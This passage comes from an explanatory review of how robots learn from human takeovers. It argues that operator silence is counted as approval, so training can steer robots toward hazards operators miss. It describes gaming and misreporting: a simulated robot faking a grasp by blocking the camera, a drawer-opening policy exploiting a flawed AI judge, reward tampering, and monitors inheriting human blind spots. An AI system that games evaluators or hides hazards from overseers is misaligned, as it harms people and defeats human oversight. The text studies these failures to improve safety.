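where P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to the class and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P\* to one half for corrections and to zero for the actions just before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the other robot actions make up the rest. For an invented mix of data, the weights are:

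| Class | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Training minimises the average of −w log π(a | s), where w is the weight and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Any positive weight therefore pushes the policy towards the recorded action. Laying the cloth over the power strip has a weight of 0.46, so each of the twenty repetitions counts almost half as much as a demonstration.

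Late takeovers leave dangerous actions in the data as well. Suppose a pot starts to slip a minute before the operator steps in. The robot performs about 450 actions in that time, and Sirius drops the last 15 and copies the other 435.

Copying uninterrupted work makes robots better at their tasks. Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots compared with the best earlier methods. When Liu and colleagues gave corrections more than half the training weight, performance fell, probably because the training data became less varied. But they measured only success at tasks such as fitting gears and packing coffee pods. They also used one operator per task, and they acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skills and risk tolerance.

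Sirius can also limit its memory by deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers first. In two simulated tasks, a memory of 500 runs worked at least as well as keeping all the runs, which numbered more than 3,000 in one task and 1,600 in the other. This could unintentionally reduce the harm from missed hazards, because the runs with the cloth in which nobody intervened would be among the first deleted. However, it would also delete recordings that someone might have checked later, and it would keep a run in which the operator missed the power strip but corrected something else.

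### Counting silence as approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that an expert provides information both by intervening and by not intervening. They express this as a constraint on the robot's estimates of value. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future cost of taking action a in state s, and let B be the highest cost the operator will tolerate. For a silent step, the constraint can be written as

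Q(s, a) ≤ B

whereas an action that provokes a takeover has to cost more than B. In a driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

When an operator misses a hazard, a false constraint enters the training. Suppose B is 10 and the true expected cost of laying the cloth over the power strip is 50. The constraint pushes the robot's estimate down to 10 or less. The robot can still choose to hang the cloth on a rail if it estimates the cost of that at 4, whereas Sirius would train it to copy what it did before.

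Korkmaz and Bıyık interpret silence in the same way, writing that the robot's actions were "already good enough" if the person chose not to intervene. MILE trains the policy together with a model of the operator's decisions. At each silent step, it adds a penalty of −log(1 − φ), where φ is the model's predicted takeover probability. The penalty is 1.93 when φ is 0.855, but only 0.05 when φ is 0.0475. Each silence over the power strip therefore trains the model to predict a lower takeover probability there and also adjusts the policy.

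### Rewarding the absence of takeovers

Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns to collect as much reward as possible. The robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The training data includes all steps, whether the robot or the operator was in control. Since 0 is the highest reward available, the robot earns as much for laying the cloth over the power strip unnoticed as it does for perfect work.

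RLIF depends more on whether operators recognise that something is wrong than on how well they correct it. In one simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a pen, with corrections from a poor controller that scored about 10 on a scale where a good one scores 100. RLIF reached 64 and HG-DAgger 29. When takeovers came at random moments instead, RLIF reached only 28. Its performance also declined when Luo and colleagues made the simulated operator's judgement of the robot less accurate.

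With a human operator, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded every time. An operator can easily see when a peg is not going in, so we can learn little from this success about hazards that are harder to recognise.

### Inferring what is forbidden

Another family of methods looks for forbidden states and actions by asking what demonstrators avoided. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known task and a known reward, and assume that the probability of a path is proportional to e^R, where R is the path's total reward. If people keep taking a worse path, something probably forbids the better one. The method looks for the constraint C that satisfies

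C\* = arg max P(paths that C rules out), provided that C rules out no demonstrated path

Suppose carrying a cloth over the power strip has a reward of −3, and taking the longer way around has a reward of −5. Without a constraint, a demonstrator would go over the strip about 88% of the time, and the chance of ten demonstrations all going around it would be less than one in a billion. If all ten do go around, the method therefore infers that the power strip is off limits. If one of the ten goes over it, the method cannot infer this constraint, because the constraint would make that demonstration impossible.

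Scobee and Sastry state this requirement and hoped to relax it in later work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption, that experts obey the true constraints. According to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the search begins with no constraints, so everything is allowed at first, and adds the ones that best explain the demonstrations. A hazard that lies out of everyone's way stays allowed, because demonstrators avoid it without changing their route and no constraint is needed to explain what they did.

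These methods learn from demonstrations rather than takeovers, so their relevance to an operator's silence is inferred. If engineers treated uninterrupted robot runs as demonstrations, one run in a thousand with a missed hazard would be enough to keep the robot from learning the constraint that rules out that hazard. In Sirius, by contrast, one such run would have little influence.

### Practice in 2026

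Current systems still use these older ideas, often in combination. Zhu and colleagues' system copies recorded actions, with extra weight on new corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections only as soft guidance because they found them unreliable. Pronovost and colleagues' RIFT keeps RLIF's reward but adds a penalty for moving away from the prior policy.

*UniIntervene++* builds on HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning system that keeps every step in one dataset, whether or not the operator intervened, and puts corrections in a second dataset with the demonstrations. It trains on both. The reward comes from the task, so the robot isn't rewarded just because the operator didn't intervene. But a robot that tidies the kitchen and leaves the wet cloth on the power strip still receives the full reward for tidying. Here the mistake is in the task reward, which leaves out the hazard, and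 an operator who doesn't intervene does nothing to correct it.

### How a hazard can look safer than harmless behaviour

In RLIF and RIFT, an action that prompts a takeover with probability φ earns an average immediate reward of −φ, so the robot learns from φ. This probability depends on whether there is a hazard and how the operator responds.

The earlier formula for φ assumed that operators act on every hazard they recognise. To drop that assumption, let r be the chance that a recognised hazard prompts a takeover, and let h be 1 if the state and action are a hazard and 0 if they are not. An operator who accepts the risk or reacts too late lowers r. If there is no hazard, the operator takes over needlessly with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Adding the two cases gives

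φ = h·q·r + (1 − h)·f

The formula assumes that operators do not interrupt an unrecognised hazard for some other reason. With r at 0.95 and f at 0.08, it gives:

| Situation | Is it a hazard? | q | φ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan carried towards a child | Yes | 0.9 | 0.855 | −0.855 |
| Wet cloth over a live power strip | Yes | 0.05 | 0.0475 | −0.0475 |
| Harmless but odd movement | No | – | 0.08 | −0.08 |

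The robot infers that laying the cloth over the power strip is safer than making the odd movement. These probabilities are illustrative, but recognition of hazards can vary this much, as it did between the pan and the bucket when parents watched the kitchen film from adult height.

The order reverses in this way only if q × r is less than f. Here, q has to be below about 8.4%. If f were 2%, q would have to be below 2.1%. The danger also has to look more ordinary than the harmless movement. If operators interrupted the cloth for unrelated reasons 2% of the time, φ would rise to 6.7%, still below the figure for the odd movement. If they did so 8% of the time, φ would be 12.4% and the order would be correct again.

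Even when the order is correct, the size of the penalty reflects how easily people recognise a danger rather than how much harm it could do. A possibly fatal shock that half of operators recognise would have a φ of 0.475, while a plate about to fall off the counter, which nearly everyone recognises, could have a φ of 0.9.

An experiment by Pronovost and colleagues seems more reassuring. They trained a simulated spacecraft to land while randomly suppressing a simulated operator's takeovers. If the operator misses a share p of the occasions for a takeover, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p). RIFT still landed successfully 97% of the time when the operator missed 95% of these occasions, compared with 99% when the operator missed none.

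An operator with a q of 0.05 also misses 95% of hazards, but in the simulation every kind of mistake was equally likely to go unnoticed, and in this test harmless behaviour never prompted a takeover. Given enough attempts, a small penalty was therefore enough to mark an action as bad. A real operator mainly misses particular dangers. When takeovers depended only on the spacecraft's horizontal state, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which the takeover rule did not cover.

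### Why many silences can mean so little

The same formula shows how much one silence should change a robot's estimate of danger. Suppose 10% of actions of a certain kind are hazards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action is a hazard after one silence is

0.1 × (1 − qr) / [0.1 × (1 − qr) + 0.9 × (1 − f)]

For a danger that people recognise as easily as the hot pan, this probability falls from 10% to 1.7%. For one that they recognise as rarely as the wet power strip, it rises slightly, to 10.3%, because operators interrupt harmless actions more often than they interrupt this hazard. The lack of an intervention is therefore good evidence that a danger the operator would recognise is absent, but almost no evidence about a danger they would not recognise. None of the training rules above makes this distinction.

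Repeated silences from the same operator add little evidence that an action is safe. Suppose that 90% of operators know about a pan-like hazard and act on it 95% of the time, while the other 10% never recognise it. One silence still reduces the probability of a hazard to 1.7%. Three silences from the same operator reduce it only to 1.4%, whereas three independent silences would reduce it to about 0.04%. More silences do not lower it further, because if the action is a hazard, this operator almost certainly doesn't know about it.

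A method like Sirius nevertheless counts every action separately. At about 15 actions every two seconds, an hour without intervention from one operator adds about 27,000 actions. The next version of the policy copies those actions and produces more like them for the same operator to watch.

### When the lesson corrects itself

Some missed hazards later cause a failure that the operator does notice. The pot with the loosening grip eventually slips, and the operator takes over. Reinforcement learning can then pass the blame back to the earlier actions, because it values an action by what follows as well as by its immediate reward:

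Q(s, a) = reward + γ × (value of the next state)

Here a higher Q is better, and γ is slightly below 1. If an action makes a takeover certain k steps later, its Q-value is −γ^k, so an action with no immediate penalty can still have a low value. Pronovost and colleagues show that, to avoid all takeovers, a policy must also avoid actions that don't prompt a takeover themselves but lead to states where one is unavoidable.

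The longer before the takeover an action happens, the less blame it gets. With γ at 0.99 and 7.5 actions a second, an action ten seconds before the takeover has a value of −0.47, and one a minute before has a value of −0.01. In the earlier example of the leaking gripper, the grip weakened for 100 seconds before the pot moved. The first action in that period would have a value of only −0.0005, too small for the robot to learn much from.

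The robot also needs a way to tell the faulty situation from a normal one. If its data include the gripper's force, it can learn that carrying a pot with a weak grip leads to takeovers and that a firm grip does not. If the data include only camera images, weak and firm grips look the same until the pot slips, so the robot can learn only that carrying pots sometimes goes wrong.

Evidence from simulation on delayed takeovers is mixed. In the spacecraft task, Pronovost and colleagues delayed each takeover by a fixed number of steps after the mistake that caused it. RLIF succeeded 62% of the time without a delay but only 1% with a 32-step delay. RIFT stayed at about 99% even with a 64-step delay. RIFT could fall back on the prior policy, so this result does not show that it traced every late takeover to its cause.

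Cloning has no comparable way to trace a failure back to earlier actions. HG-DAgger learns what the operator did after the pot slipped, and Sirius also removes the two seconds before the takeover from its training data, but neither learns that the grip was already failing a minute earlier. An engineer could extend the window, but would have to know how long the fault had been building up.

Even reinforcement learning cannot correct a wrong lesson if the failure never appears in the data. The wet cloth may do no harm until someone touches the power strip an hour after the robot has finished. By then the recording has ended, with a reward of 0 or a reward for completing the task. A shock during the recording would reach the training data only if it affected the reward or led someone to take over. Such corrections also come late, since the robot learns from a failure that a better-informed operator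 might have prevented.

### Monitors that learn from human judgement

Watching a robot all day is tiring, so researchers have trained models to monitor it and decide when it should stop or ask for help. Some learn what counts as dangerous from the same operators whose attention they are meant to replace. Others also use signals that do not depend on the operator's judgement.

| Monitor | When it learns that no help is needed | Signals besides human judgement |
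|---|---|---|
| AIM (2025) | The robot acts as the human did | None in its decision to ask for help |
| Sirius runtime monitor (2023) | No takeover follows shortly afterwards | Distance from the human demonstrations |
| ILeSiA (2024) | Nobody marks the images as risky | Unfamiliar camera images |
| UniIntervene++ (2026) | The robot earns more task reward without help | Task reward and recent force readings |

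Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train an adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) to score how much the robot needs help. In states where a human was in control, the human's action gets −1, and the robot's proposed action gets +1 if it differs enough from the human's. AIM then spreads these scores to other recorded steps according to what followed them. The robot asks for help when its proposed action has a high score.

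Cai and colleagues designed AIM to avoid a weakness of monitors that react to the robot's uncertainty. In one simulated drive, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human judged that an intervention was needed, but the uncertainty measure did not rise enough to trigger a request. AIM follows human judgement more closely, which helps in a case like this but not when the human is wrong. If an operator takes over to straighten the cloth and lays it over the power strip, AIM gives that action a score of −1.

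AIM can also make such an error harder to discover. After an initial period of human-gated learning, the operator helps only when the robot requests it. If AIM has learned that the robot needs no help with the power strip, the robot will not alert the operator to it.

The Sirius runtime monitor adds a check for unfamiliar situations. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) train a failure classifier on the moments just before human takeovers, treating each takeover as the person's judgement that something is going wrong. A second model predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. The robot requests supervision if the classifier repeatedly predicts failure, or if the predicted states are too far from anything in the human demonstrations.

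The classifier treats a hazard that nobody interrupts as an example of normal work. The distance check could still catch the hazard if the demonstrations contained nothing similar, even if no operator would recognise the danger. But if a demonstrator laid a wet cloth over a power strip, the hazard resembles the demonstrations and both checks can miss it.

ILeSiA, from Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *ILeSiA*, watches a robot arm through a camera on the arm. It counts every image from a run as safe if nobody raises a risk flag, and it counts every image from the original demonstration as safe too. With only safe images to learn from, it would always predict "safe", so the researchers add plain black and white images labelled as risky. Its risk score is

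risk = μ + σ

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here μ is the risk predicted from labelled images, and σ is the model's uncertainty, which rises when an image is unlike the training images. The robot pauses if the score exceeds 0.5.

The uncertainty term helps ILeSiA detect unfamiliar dangers. Vanc and colleagues tested the system with events it had not seen in training, such as a hand or tangled cables entering the view. It detected between 74% and 92% of them, depending on the task, while an ordinary neural network detected between 28% and 52%. But they had made sure the camera showed enough for a human supervisor to identify the faults, so the tests did not cover dangers outside the view. They leave force sensors and microphones to future work.

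When ILeSiA pauses, it asks the supervisor whether the situation is safe. Suppose the first wet cloth on a power strip gives a μ of 0 and a σ of 0.7, so the robot stops because the image is unusual. A supervisor who does not know about the danger answers "safe", and ILeSiA adds the image to its training data as safe. The next time, σ might be only 0.1, and the robot carries on despite the danger.

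*UniIntervene++* depends least on the operator's judgement. It chooses between the learned policy and two automatic forms of help. One steers the robot back towards a demonstrated path, and the other follows a programmed plan. It learns this choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for each use of help and for taking a long time. People take over only as a safety override, and across five real tasks they controlled the robot for an average of 0.77% of training steps.

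The system's inputs include recent force readings, which might reveal a hand behind a door or a grip that is starting to fail. But the system learns to respond to those readings only if they help it predict the task reward. If the robot can push the door open despite the hand and finish the task, asking for help only adds a penalty, so the system learns to let the robot continue.

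## Can training to avoid interventions make a robot more dangerous?

Training on takeovers can fail to reduce a hazard that operators miss, and might increase it. A robot that laid a wet cloth over a live power strip in one run out of ten before training may do so just as often afterwards, or training might raise the rate to one run out of three.

Training does not remove a hazard if nothing in the training data penalises it. Training moves the robot towards the hazard only if the robot has other ways of doing the job, operators interrupt those more often, and training favours whatever operators interrupt least. Nobody appears to have tested this with human operators who missed a hazard. The case for it rests on mathematics, simulations and experiments in which a robot learned from a different kind of flawed judge.

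### The lander that never lands

In their paper on the geometry of avoiding interventions, Pronovost and colleagues ask what a robot learns if its only aim is to have few takeovers. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state s and takes each action a there, written d(s, a). The policy's takeover rate is then a weighted sum:

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is the intervention probability.

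The visit frequencies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in far more than three dimensions. Finding the policies with the lowest takeover rate is like lowering this solid onto a table. It may touch the table at a single corner or rest on a whole face. If it rests on a face, all the policies on that face share the lowest takeover rate, so we can't use takeovers alone to choose between them.

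The size of the face depends on what makes the operator step in. If the operator interrupts every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids takeovers, so the face is a single point. If the operator interrupts only one bad action in one state, every policy that avoids that action is on the face, including policies that never finish the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the takeovers are by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies on the face. They also prove that if the face contains more than one policy, any fixed rule for choosing among them will pick the wrong one for some task.

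In one experiment, a simulated operator stopped a simulated lunar lander when it descended too fast near the ground. The lander could avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. Trained with RLIF, which penalises only takeovers, it learned to stay away. The policies also varied a lot from one training run to the next, because many ways of not landing avoided the penalty equally well.

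Their own method, RIFT, did learn to land. At each step its reward is

−φ(s, a) − ω × (distance from the prior policy)

where ω sets how strongly training holds the robot to its earlier behaviour. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The prior policy had learned from demonstrations of successful landings, so staying close to it favoured landing over hovering.

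RIFT's results depend on what the prior policy already contains. RIFT hardly changed the success rate when it was used with a prior policy that had been trained only to avoid takeovers and that succeeded in nearly half its attempts. The best policy under RIFT's objective provably never has a higher takeover rate than the prior policy, but this guarantee does not extend to harm.

A robot can learn to avoid takeovers even when takeovers aren't penalised. In another test, the researchers set the penalty to zero but treated each takeover as the end of the run. The lander still learned to avoid takeovers because a run that ends early earns no further reward. Its success rate fell sharply. An engineer who stops recording at each takeover could create the same incentive by accident.

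### What this means for a missed hazard

The experiments measured task success and used simulated operators, so applying the argument to hazards that operators miss is an inference. When almost nobody recognises a hazard, φ is close to zero there, so policies that include the hazard lie on or near the face with the fewest takeovers.

Training a robot to avoid takeovers pushes it towards a hazard if operators sometimes interrupt the safe alternative and almost never interrupt the hazard. If operators never interrupt either one, the training favours neither, and the robot's choice depends on other factors, such as a reward for speed or its earlier habits.

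That situation is plausible because safe behaviour is often slow, and stalled progress prompted many of the takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded. A robot that waits at a door until it has confirmed that nobody is on the other side may therefore lead to more takeovers than one that pushes straight through.

### Three routes through a kitchen

Suppose the kitchen robot can carry a hot pot to the table by three routes. The numbers are invented to show how the mechanism works.

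| Route | Danger | Takeover rate | Injuries | Share of runs before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, past a child's play area | The operator always sees it and stops the robot in time | 0.30 | None | 60% |
| B, through a door | Someone's hand may be behind the door, out of view | 0.01 | 1 in 500 runs | 10% |
| C, the long way round | None, but the robot is slow and operators sometimes step in | 0.05 | None | 30% |

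In 10,000 runs, the prior policy leads to 1,960 takeovers, with 1,800 on route A, 10 on route B and 150 on route C. The 1,000 runs on route B, which goes through the door, injure two people. If training only minimises takeovers, the robot always takes route B. Over 10,000 runs, takeovers then fall to 100 and injuries rise to 20.

Staying close to the prior policy reduces the damage. For a single choice between routes, RIFT's objective has an exact solution:

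new share ∝ prior share × exp(−φ/ω)

With ω at 0.1, route A's share is multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, B's by 0.90 and C's by 0.61. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, the robot uses A for about 10% of runs, B for 30% and C for 60%. Other values of ω give:

| Training | A | B | C | Takeovers in 10,000 runs | Injuries in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1,960 | 2 |
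| ω = 1 | 54% | 12% | 34% | 1,793 | 2.4 |
| ω = 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 627 | 6 |
| ω = 0.01 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 121 | 19 |
| Minimise takeovers only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 20 |

Every step that reduces takeovers also increases injuries. Pronovost and colleagues found that RIFT performed its task almost equally well across a 10- to 100-fold range of ω. In the kitchen, lowering ω from 0.1 to 0.01 would triple the injuries, but an engineer who chose ω by counting delivered pots might see no difference.

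Route B's share can grow even if operators interrupt it more often than the safe route, C. Suppose they took over in 10% of runs on B, twice the rate on C. With ω at 0.1, B's share would still rise from 10% to about 15%, because its takeover rate would be below the prior policy's average of 20.5% and it would gain some of the runs that leave route A. Stronger training would reverse this. At ω = 0.01, B's share would fall to 0.2%, and nearly all runs would use route C.

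The outcome also depends on operators catching every danger on route A. If they missed 1% of the 1,800 dangerous runs there, and each miss injured someone, the prior policy would cause 20 injuries, 18 on A and two on B. Moving entirely to B would leave the total at 20, and the intermediate policy with ω at 0.1 would cut it to about nine. Training to avoid takeovers can therefore make a robot safer if operators notice most dangers but occasionally react too late. It becomes harmful when it moves the robot from dangers that operators catch to dangers they do not see.

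### Robots that learned to look right

The best-known case of a robot exploiting a person's limited view comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In its method, a person watches two short video clips of a robot and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains to act in ways the model predicts the person will prefer. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

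*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a recent collection of such cases, points out that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This is a single anecdote with no failure rates, and a false grasp is not a hazard. But it shows that training can produce a behaviour that nobody demonstrated and that fools people watching through a camera.

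In the paper behind the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed the usual penalties for large torques from their simulated tasks, because a human supervisor cannot see torque. This made the test of learning from human judgement fair, but it also meant that the reward did not discourage a robot from using more force than it needed, unless the force changed how the robot looked. The clips shown to supervisors were only one or two seconds long, too short to show most slowly developing faults.

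Christiano and colleagues saw a problem similar to the lander's when they collected all the human feedback at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the ball in play endlessly.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why a limited view has this effect. In its model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever recording seems better on average. Ordinary training treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the policy learns to make its behaviour look as good as possible.

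Suppose delivering a pot is worth 10 points by route B and 9 by the slower route C, and an injury subtracts 1,000 points. If B causes one injury in every 500 runs, it is worth an average of 10 − 1,000/500, or 8 points, so C is better. An evaluator who cannot see behind the door and does not suspect a hazard still values B at 10. Training therefore favours B, and the evaluator overestimates the value of the robot's work by an average of 2 points per run, compared with 0 on route C.

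Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, although the robot need not intend to deceive anyone. They prove that a policy that looks best but is not the best must inflate the evaluator's estimate in this way, sacrifice real performance to make its good work more visible, or do both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. It also concerns people who compare recordings rather than operators who take over, so it supports the argument about missed hazards only by analogy.

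### A wrong drawer on a real robot

The closest evidence from robots comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model as the judge instead of a person. The model, Robometer, estimates from camera images and an instruction whether the robot has succeeded. The task was to open the middle drawer, but Robometer often gave the robot a high score for opening the upper one.

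In simulation, training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from a starting point of 17.2%. It also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer was open raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training:

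| Training in simulation | Success on the real arm | Wrong drawer on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures almost as highly as successes. In the initial policy's attempts, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Most other failures made no progress and scored very low. Training moved the robot away from those low-scoring failures and towards both successes and wrong-drawer failures, much as the kitchen robot leaves route A for both B and C.

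Luo and colleagues explain this with the same exponential rule as in the kitchen example, but with a score to maximise instead of a takeover rate to minimise. Under light training, a behaviour becomes more common if it scores above the average of the behaviours it can replace. They used the rule to predict in which of three cube arrangements a robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

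Gentler training only slowed the effect in the drawer task. The further training moved a policy from its starting point, the more often it opened the wrong drawer.

Opening the wrong drawer is a mistake, not a hazard, and Robometer may miss different errors than a person would. But the experiment still demonstrates the mechanism, because Robometer overlooked one kind of error and training made that error more common while the success rate rose. Robometer also looked reliable by the usual test. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

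A robot also has to come across a loophole before exploiting it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated arm could tamper with its own reward by staying in a particular region. It typically discovered this only when its target happened to appear there, and then learned to exploit it consistently. A hazard the prior policy never encounters is therefore less likely to grow than one it already encounters in a tenth of its runs.

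### Does copying avoid the problem?

One reply is that many robots learn by copying actions, not by minimising takeovers. HG-DAgger copies only the operator's corrections, so its training objective does not favour situations in which nobody intervenes.

The preference can return if engineers discard behaviour that led to a takeover. Suppose they drop every interrupted run, train a new policy to copy the remaining ones, and repeat the process n times. Each route's share is then proportional to

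prior share × (1 − φ)ⁿ

Route B's share grows from 10% to 15% after two rounds, 32% after ten and 72% after fifty. Copying what survives has nearly the same effect as penalising takeovers, but takes much longer. Many projects run only a few rounds, so the shift may stay small.

This calculation leaves out the operators' corrections, which could matter more. If operators who stop the robot on route A send it along route C, copying them makes the robot safer. But if they send it through the door because that way is shorter and looks clear, even HG-DAgger will teach the robot to use route B. Copying operators is therefore less likely than training to avoid interventions to drive a robot towards a hazard they missed, but it still teaches the robot to take routes that they wrongly believe are safe.

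### Can a task reward or an accident correct it?

A task reward can stop the lander from hovering, because hovering does not complete the task. It helps less when the robot can succeed despite the hazard. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the pot, discounted by 1% for every step it takes. If route B takes 100 steps and C takes 150, B is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and C is worth 0.22. If the robot lost its whole reward whenever it injured someone, the value of B would fall by only 0.2%. The task reward would therefore favour the door even if nobody counted takeovers.

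Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, does not penalise takeovers. It adds a bonus for the operator's corrections and uses a second value estimate to keep that bonus from spreading back to the robot's actions before the takeover. Otherwise the robot could learn to repeat the mistakes that made the operator take over. As takeovers become rare, the robot learns mainly from the task reward. Q-OIL therefore removes the pressure to avoid takeovers, but it protects people from a hazard the operator misses only if the task reward accounts for that hazard.

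The drawer experiment partly supports this reply. Training on true task completion largely prevented the rise in wrong-drawer failures, because a run in which the robot opened only the wrong drawer received little reward. But Luo and colleagues also counted every run in which the robot pulled the upper drawer open by more than 20 mm, even if it also opened the middle drawer. The share of such runs rose by 5.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.6) under the completion reward, compared with 15.7 points under Robometer. A correct task reward seems to have allowed some increase in a side effect that it did not penalise.

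An accident in the training data can correct the robot only if the penalty for it is large enough. In the kitchen, an injury would have to be penalised as heavily as 20 takeovers for routes B and C to have the same expected penalty, since 0.01 + 20/500 = 0.05. The data may also contain no injuries, because there is an 82% chance that nobody gets hurt in 100 runs through the door.

### Treating silence as unknown

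Another reply is that a training method need not treat an operator's silence as approval. Statisticians call the standard version of this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) describes it as having labels for only one class, while the remaining examples could belong to either. Here, takeovers would be labelled examples of danger, and stretches without a takeover would be unlabelled.

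Roboticists already use this idea elsewhere. In *Image-based scene recognition for robot navigation considering traversable plants* (2021), a robot learns which plants it can drive through. It labels the parts of an image that show where it has driven as passable and leaves the rest unlabelled, since many plants it has not touched are passable too.

The simplest form of the method assumes that every dangerous example has the same chance c of receiving a label. Without false alarms, the probability of danger is then

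P(danger) = φ / c

With c at 0.5, the estimated probability of danger is 60% on route A, 2% on B and 10% on C. The robot still ranks the door (B) as the safest route, because dividing every takeover rate by the same number does not change their order. Correcting the order would require a separate c for each kind of hazard, which would require some idea of which hazards operators miss.

Injuries can still rise if training ignores runs without a takeover. Suppose training removes route A, which operators have shown to be dangerous, and gives B and C no credit for runs without a takeover. If B and C keep their relative shares, the robot uses B for 25% of runs and C for 75%. Takeovers fall to 400, but injuries rise from two to five. Treating the safety of runs without a takeover as unknown prevents a complete move to B, but the runs that used A still need a safe route, and takeover data doesn't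 show which route is safe.

Engineers could also try to make the meaning of silence clearer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the learning program would treat their silence as praise, and told others that it would treat it as criticism. An operator who knows that silence counts as approval may watch more carefully, but will still approve of a hazard they do not understand.

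A more ambitious approach is to model what the operator can see. In four tests on simple software tasks, Lang and colleagues found that a method with an exact model of the evaluator's view learned the best policy three times, while the ordinary method never did. In the remaining test, the feedback fit more than one idea of what the evaluator wanted, and more feedback of the same kind would not have shown which was right. A model of the kitchen camera's view could likewise show that the operator's silence gives no information about the space behind the door, but it could not show whether a hand is there.

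### Why fewer takeovers do not show that a robot is safer

Developers often read a falling takeover rate as progress. Jin and colleagues describe takeovers as frequent early in training and rarer as the policy improves. Pronovost and colleagues suggest that training with RIFT could continue until the takeover rate falls below a chosen threshold. Both views are reasonable if operators recognise most of what can go wrong.

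But the takeover rate also falls if the robot moves from hazards that operators recognise to ones they miss, if operators become tired or more trusting, or if a manager tells them to intervene less. Even if operators' behaviour stays the same, robots with the same rate can pose very different risks. In the kitchen, 627 takeovers in 10,000 runs could come from a robot that uses route C in 95% of runs and A in the rest, with no injuries, or from one that uses route B in 82% of runs and A in the rest, with about 16 injuries.

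A low takeover rate does not even prove that a robot can do its job. In the lander experiment, RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid takeovers, but only RIFT landed. Pronovost and colleagues could tell the two methods apart because they also tested the policies without an operator and measured success separately from takeovers.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the average share of time steps in which an intervention is active. Interventions include the robot stopping itself or asking for help. The paper recommends reporting the rate alongside details of the detector that triggers interventions and its calibration data, because the rate depends heavily on the detector's threshold. For a human operator, the equivalent details would be who was watching, what they could see, what they knew about the hazards and when they had been told to step in.

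Some researchers count dangerous events directly. *SEVI* (2026) tests a system that automatically switches a robot to a recovery policy when its planned action looks unsafe, and reports unsafe events separately from the switch rate. Across three manipulation tasks, the system had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events during training than SQRL, an earlier safety method. The falling switch rate alone could not have shown this difference. But the count includes only events that its designers thought to define as unsafe, so a hazard that neither they nor the operator recognises would be missing from both figures.

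## How can hazards that nobody flagged be found?

To find hazards that nobody flagged, engineers need evidence that does not depend on the operator's decision to step in. A monitor trained on operator takeovers misses the same hazards the operator does. Labelling periods without a takeover as unknown, rather than safe, does not show where the missed hazards are.

### Testing operators with planted hazards

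Engineers can measure an operator's recognition probability q most directly by planting hazards and counting how many the operator catches. They can mix staged clips into ordinary footage or put harmless props, such as a power strip with no current, in the robot's way. Airports do something similar, using software to insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

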